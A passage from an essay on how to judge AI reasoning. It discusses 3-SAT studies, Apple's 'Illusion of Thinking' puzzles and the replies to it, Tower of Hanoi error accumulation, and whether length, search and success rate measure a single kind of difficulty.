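With the change of harness, Astra went from missing more than a third of the marks to missing almost none, so each score measures the model and harness together. A detective with a notebook will solve more cases than one who has to remember every clue. The notebook doesn't make her more intelligent, but it would be strange to judge what detectives can do by taking their notebooks away. The standard harness is better for comparing models, while a test of what Astra can do in use should allow it the memory it would normally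 have.

### Logical formulas near the threshold

Some researchers build problems whose difficulty they can control, so that they don't have to rely on how long people take to solve them. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) gave language models random 3-SAT formulas and varied the number of clauses per variable. Models such as GPT-4 did well when there were few clauses and badly near the threshold where formulas stop having solutions.

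Their formulas had around ten variables at most, and ten variables have only 1,024 possible assignments. With 20 clauses, a ten-variable formula has about 71 solutions on average, so a random guess has a 7% chance of being right, and small corrections may be enough to fix a wrong one. With 43 clauses, close to the threshold, the average is about 3 solutions, or 0.3% of all assignments. The models' accuracy depended heavily on how common solutions were, which suggests they were mostly making good guesses.

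The models failed because they didn't search systematically or lost track of the search. NP-completeness can't explain these failures, because a SAT solver solves any formula of this size instantly, and a patient person could do it on paper in an afternoon. The models did much better when they only had to translate the problem for a separate solver.

In a second study, *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025), Hazra and colleagues also tested DeepSeek R1, which had learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. R1's accuracy also fell on the harder formulas, but unlike the other models, it showed signs of having learned the underlying reasoning. The results of both studies are now historical, because current models are far more capable than the ones tested.

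### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs take 31 moves and 10 discs take 1,023.

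The researchers compared ordinary language models with "reasoning" models, which write out their working first. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on large ones. As puzzles approached the size at which they failed, the reasoning models began to write less, even though they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

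Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he later described as a joke that got out of hand. His paper contained mistakes, but one of its two serious objections was that the models had to write out every move, and the largest puzzles didn't fit within their output limits. When he asked instead for a program that prints the moves, models gave correct answers for 15 discs.

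Output limits can't explain all the failures. If each move takes about ten tokens (the word fragments that models write), a puzzle with 10 discs needs about 10,000 tokens. That is well within the limit of 64,000, which would only start to matter at around 13 discs. Yet the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested, had already collapsed at about 10 discs.

Lawsen also objected that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a boat under rules about who may be together. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the models still got zero for failing to do it. A capable solver should have noticed this, and a better test would have given marks for saying so.

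*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated both of Apple's experiments. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the test included only solvable puzzles, which undermined Apple's river-crossing result. Consistent with Apple's other result, they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work through it in stages.

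Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues described a system that completed the 20-disc tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They gave a language model the method and asked it for one move at a time, repeating each request and taking a vote among the answers. To have a 99% chance of finishing, such a system must average no more than about one mistake per 100 million moves. Voting made the system that accurate, although the model alone was much less reliable.

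Models in 2026 can also do more without written reasoning. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra comes close to full marks on *Think Fast*, a set of tasks that models have to answer immediately, and does much better than earlier models on every puzzle task. The testers put its 50% horizon without written reasoning at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that such horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

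### Length, search and success

Human time, the amount of search and the rate of success rank puzzles differently, so they don't all measure one underlying difficulty. Someone who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi needs no search, but solving it with 10 discs takes about 17 minutes at one move a second. The river crossing with three pairs can be solved in only 11 moves, but most people have to search for the solution. In Apple's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made around 100 correct moves on the 10-disc tower but went wrong after about four in the river crossing. The Apple researchers suspected that it had seen few examples of river crossings in training. If so, success also depended on familiarity, which the usual scales of difficulty don't include.

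METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they repeat the same thing. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour task. This makes human time a better guide to difficulty, but someone has to judge which tasks are really long. The Erdős problems had no human completion time, because nobody had solved any of them when Epoch chose them.

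The three measures usually rise together within a family of similar tasks, which is why METR's curves fit reasonably well, but they can diverge widely across families. A single number for difficulty is useful for tracking progress on one kind of work, but success at two-hour programming tasks isn't evidence enough that a system will be good at two-hour tasks in general.

### When people would fail too

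Long puzzles that require an exact answer are severe tests because a single mistake makes the answer wrong. A system that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 31 moves without error about 97% of the time, 1,023 moves about 36% of the time, and the 32,767 moves that 15 discs require almost never. Its score collapses as the tower grows, though it is equally accurate on every move. This would also explain why giving the models the method hardly helped, since their mistakes may have come from carrying it out rather than from lacking it. It doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

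Few people could recite the 1,023 moves that solve a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi without a mistake if they couldn't see the discs. Many could finish with a real tower in front of them, because they could see every disc and correct their mistakes. Giving people the tower and a model only its own text therefore doesn't compare their intelligence. A model's failure is poor evidence that it lacks general intelligence if people with the same aids would also fail, although it may be a good reason not to let the model run a long process without checks.

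The small logical formulas were a fairer test in this respect. Someone with a pencil can solve a formula with ten variables by trying values and crossing out those that lead to a contradiction. The models of 2024 could write down their working too, so their failures did count against the claim that they could reason generally. Neither puzzle would be much of a test for an agent that can run Python, like the one Epoch uses on the Erdős problems, because a short program can check all 1,024 assignments or print all 1,023 moves in well under a second.
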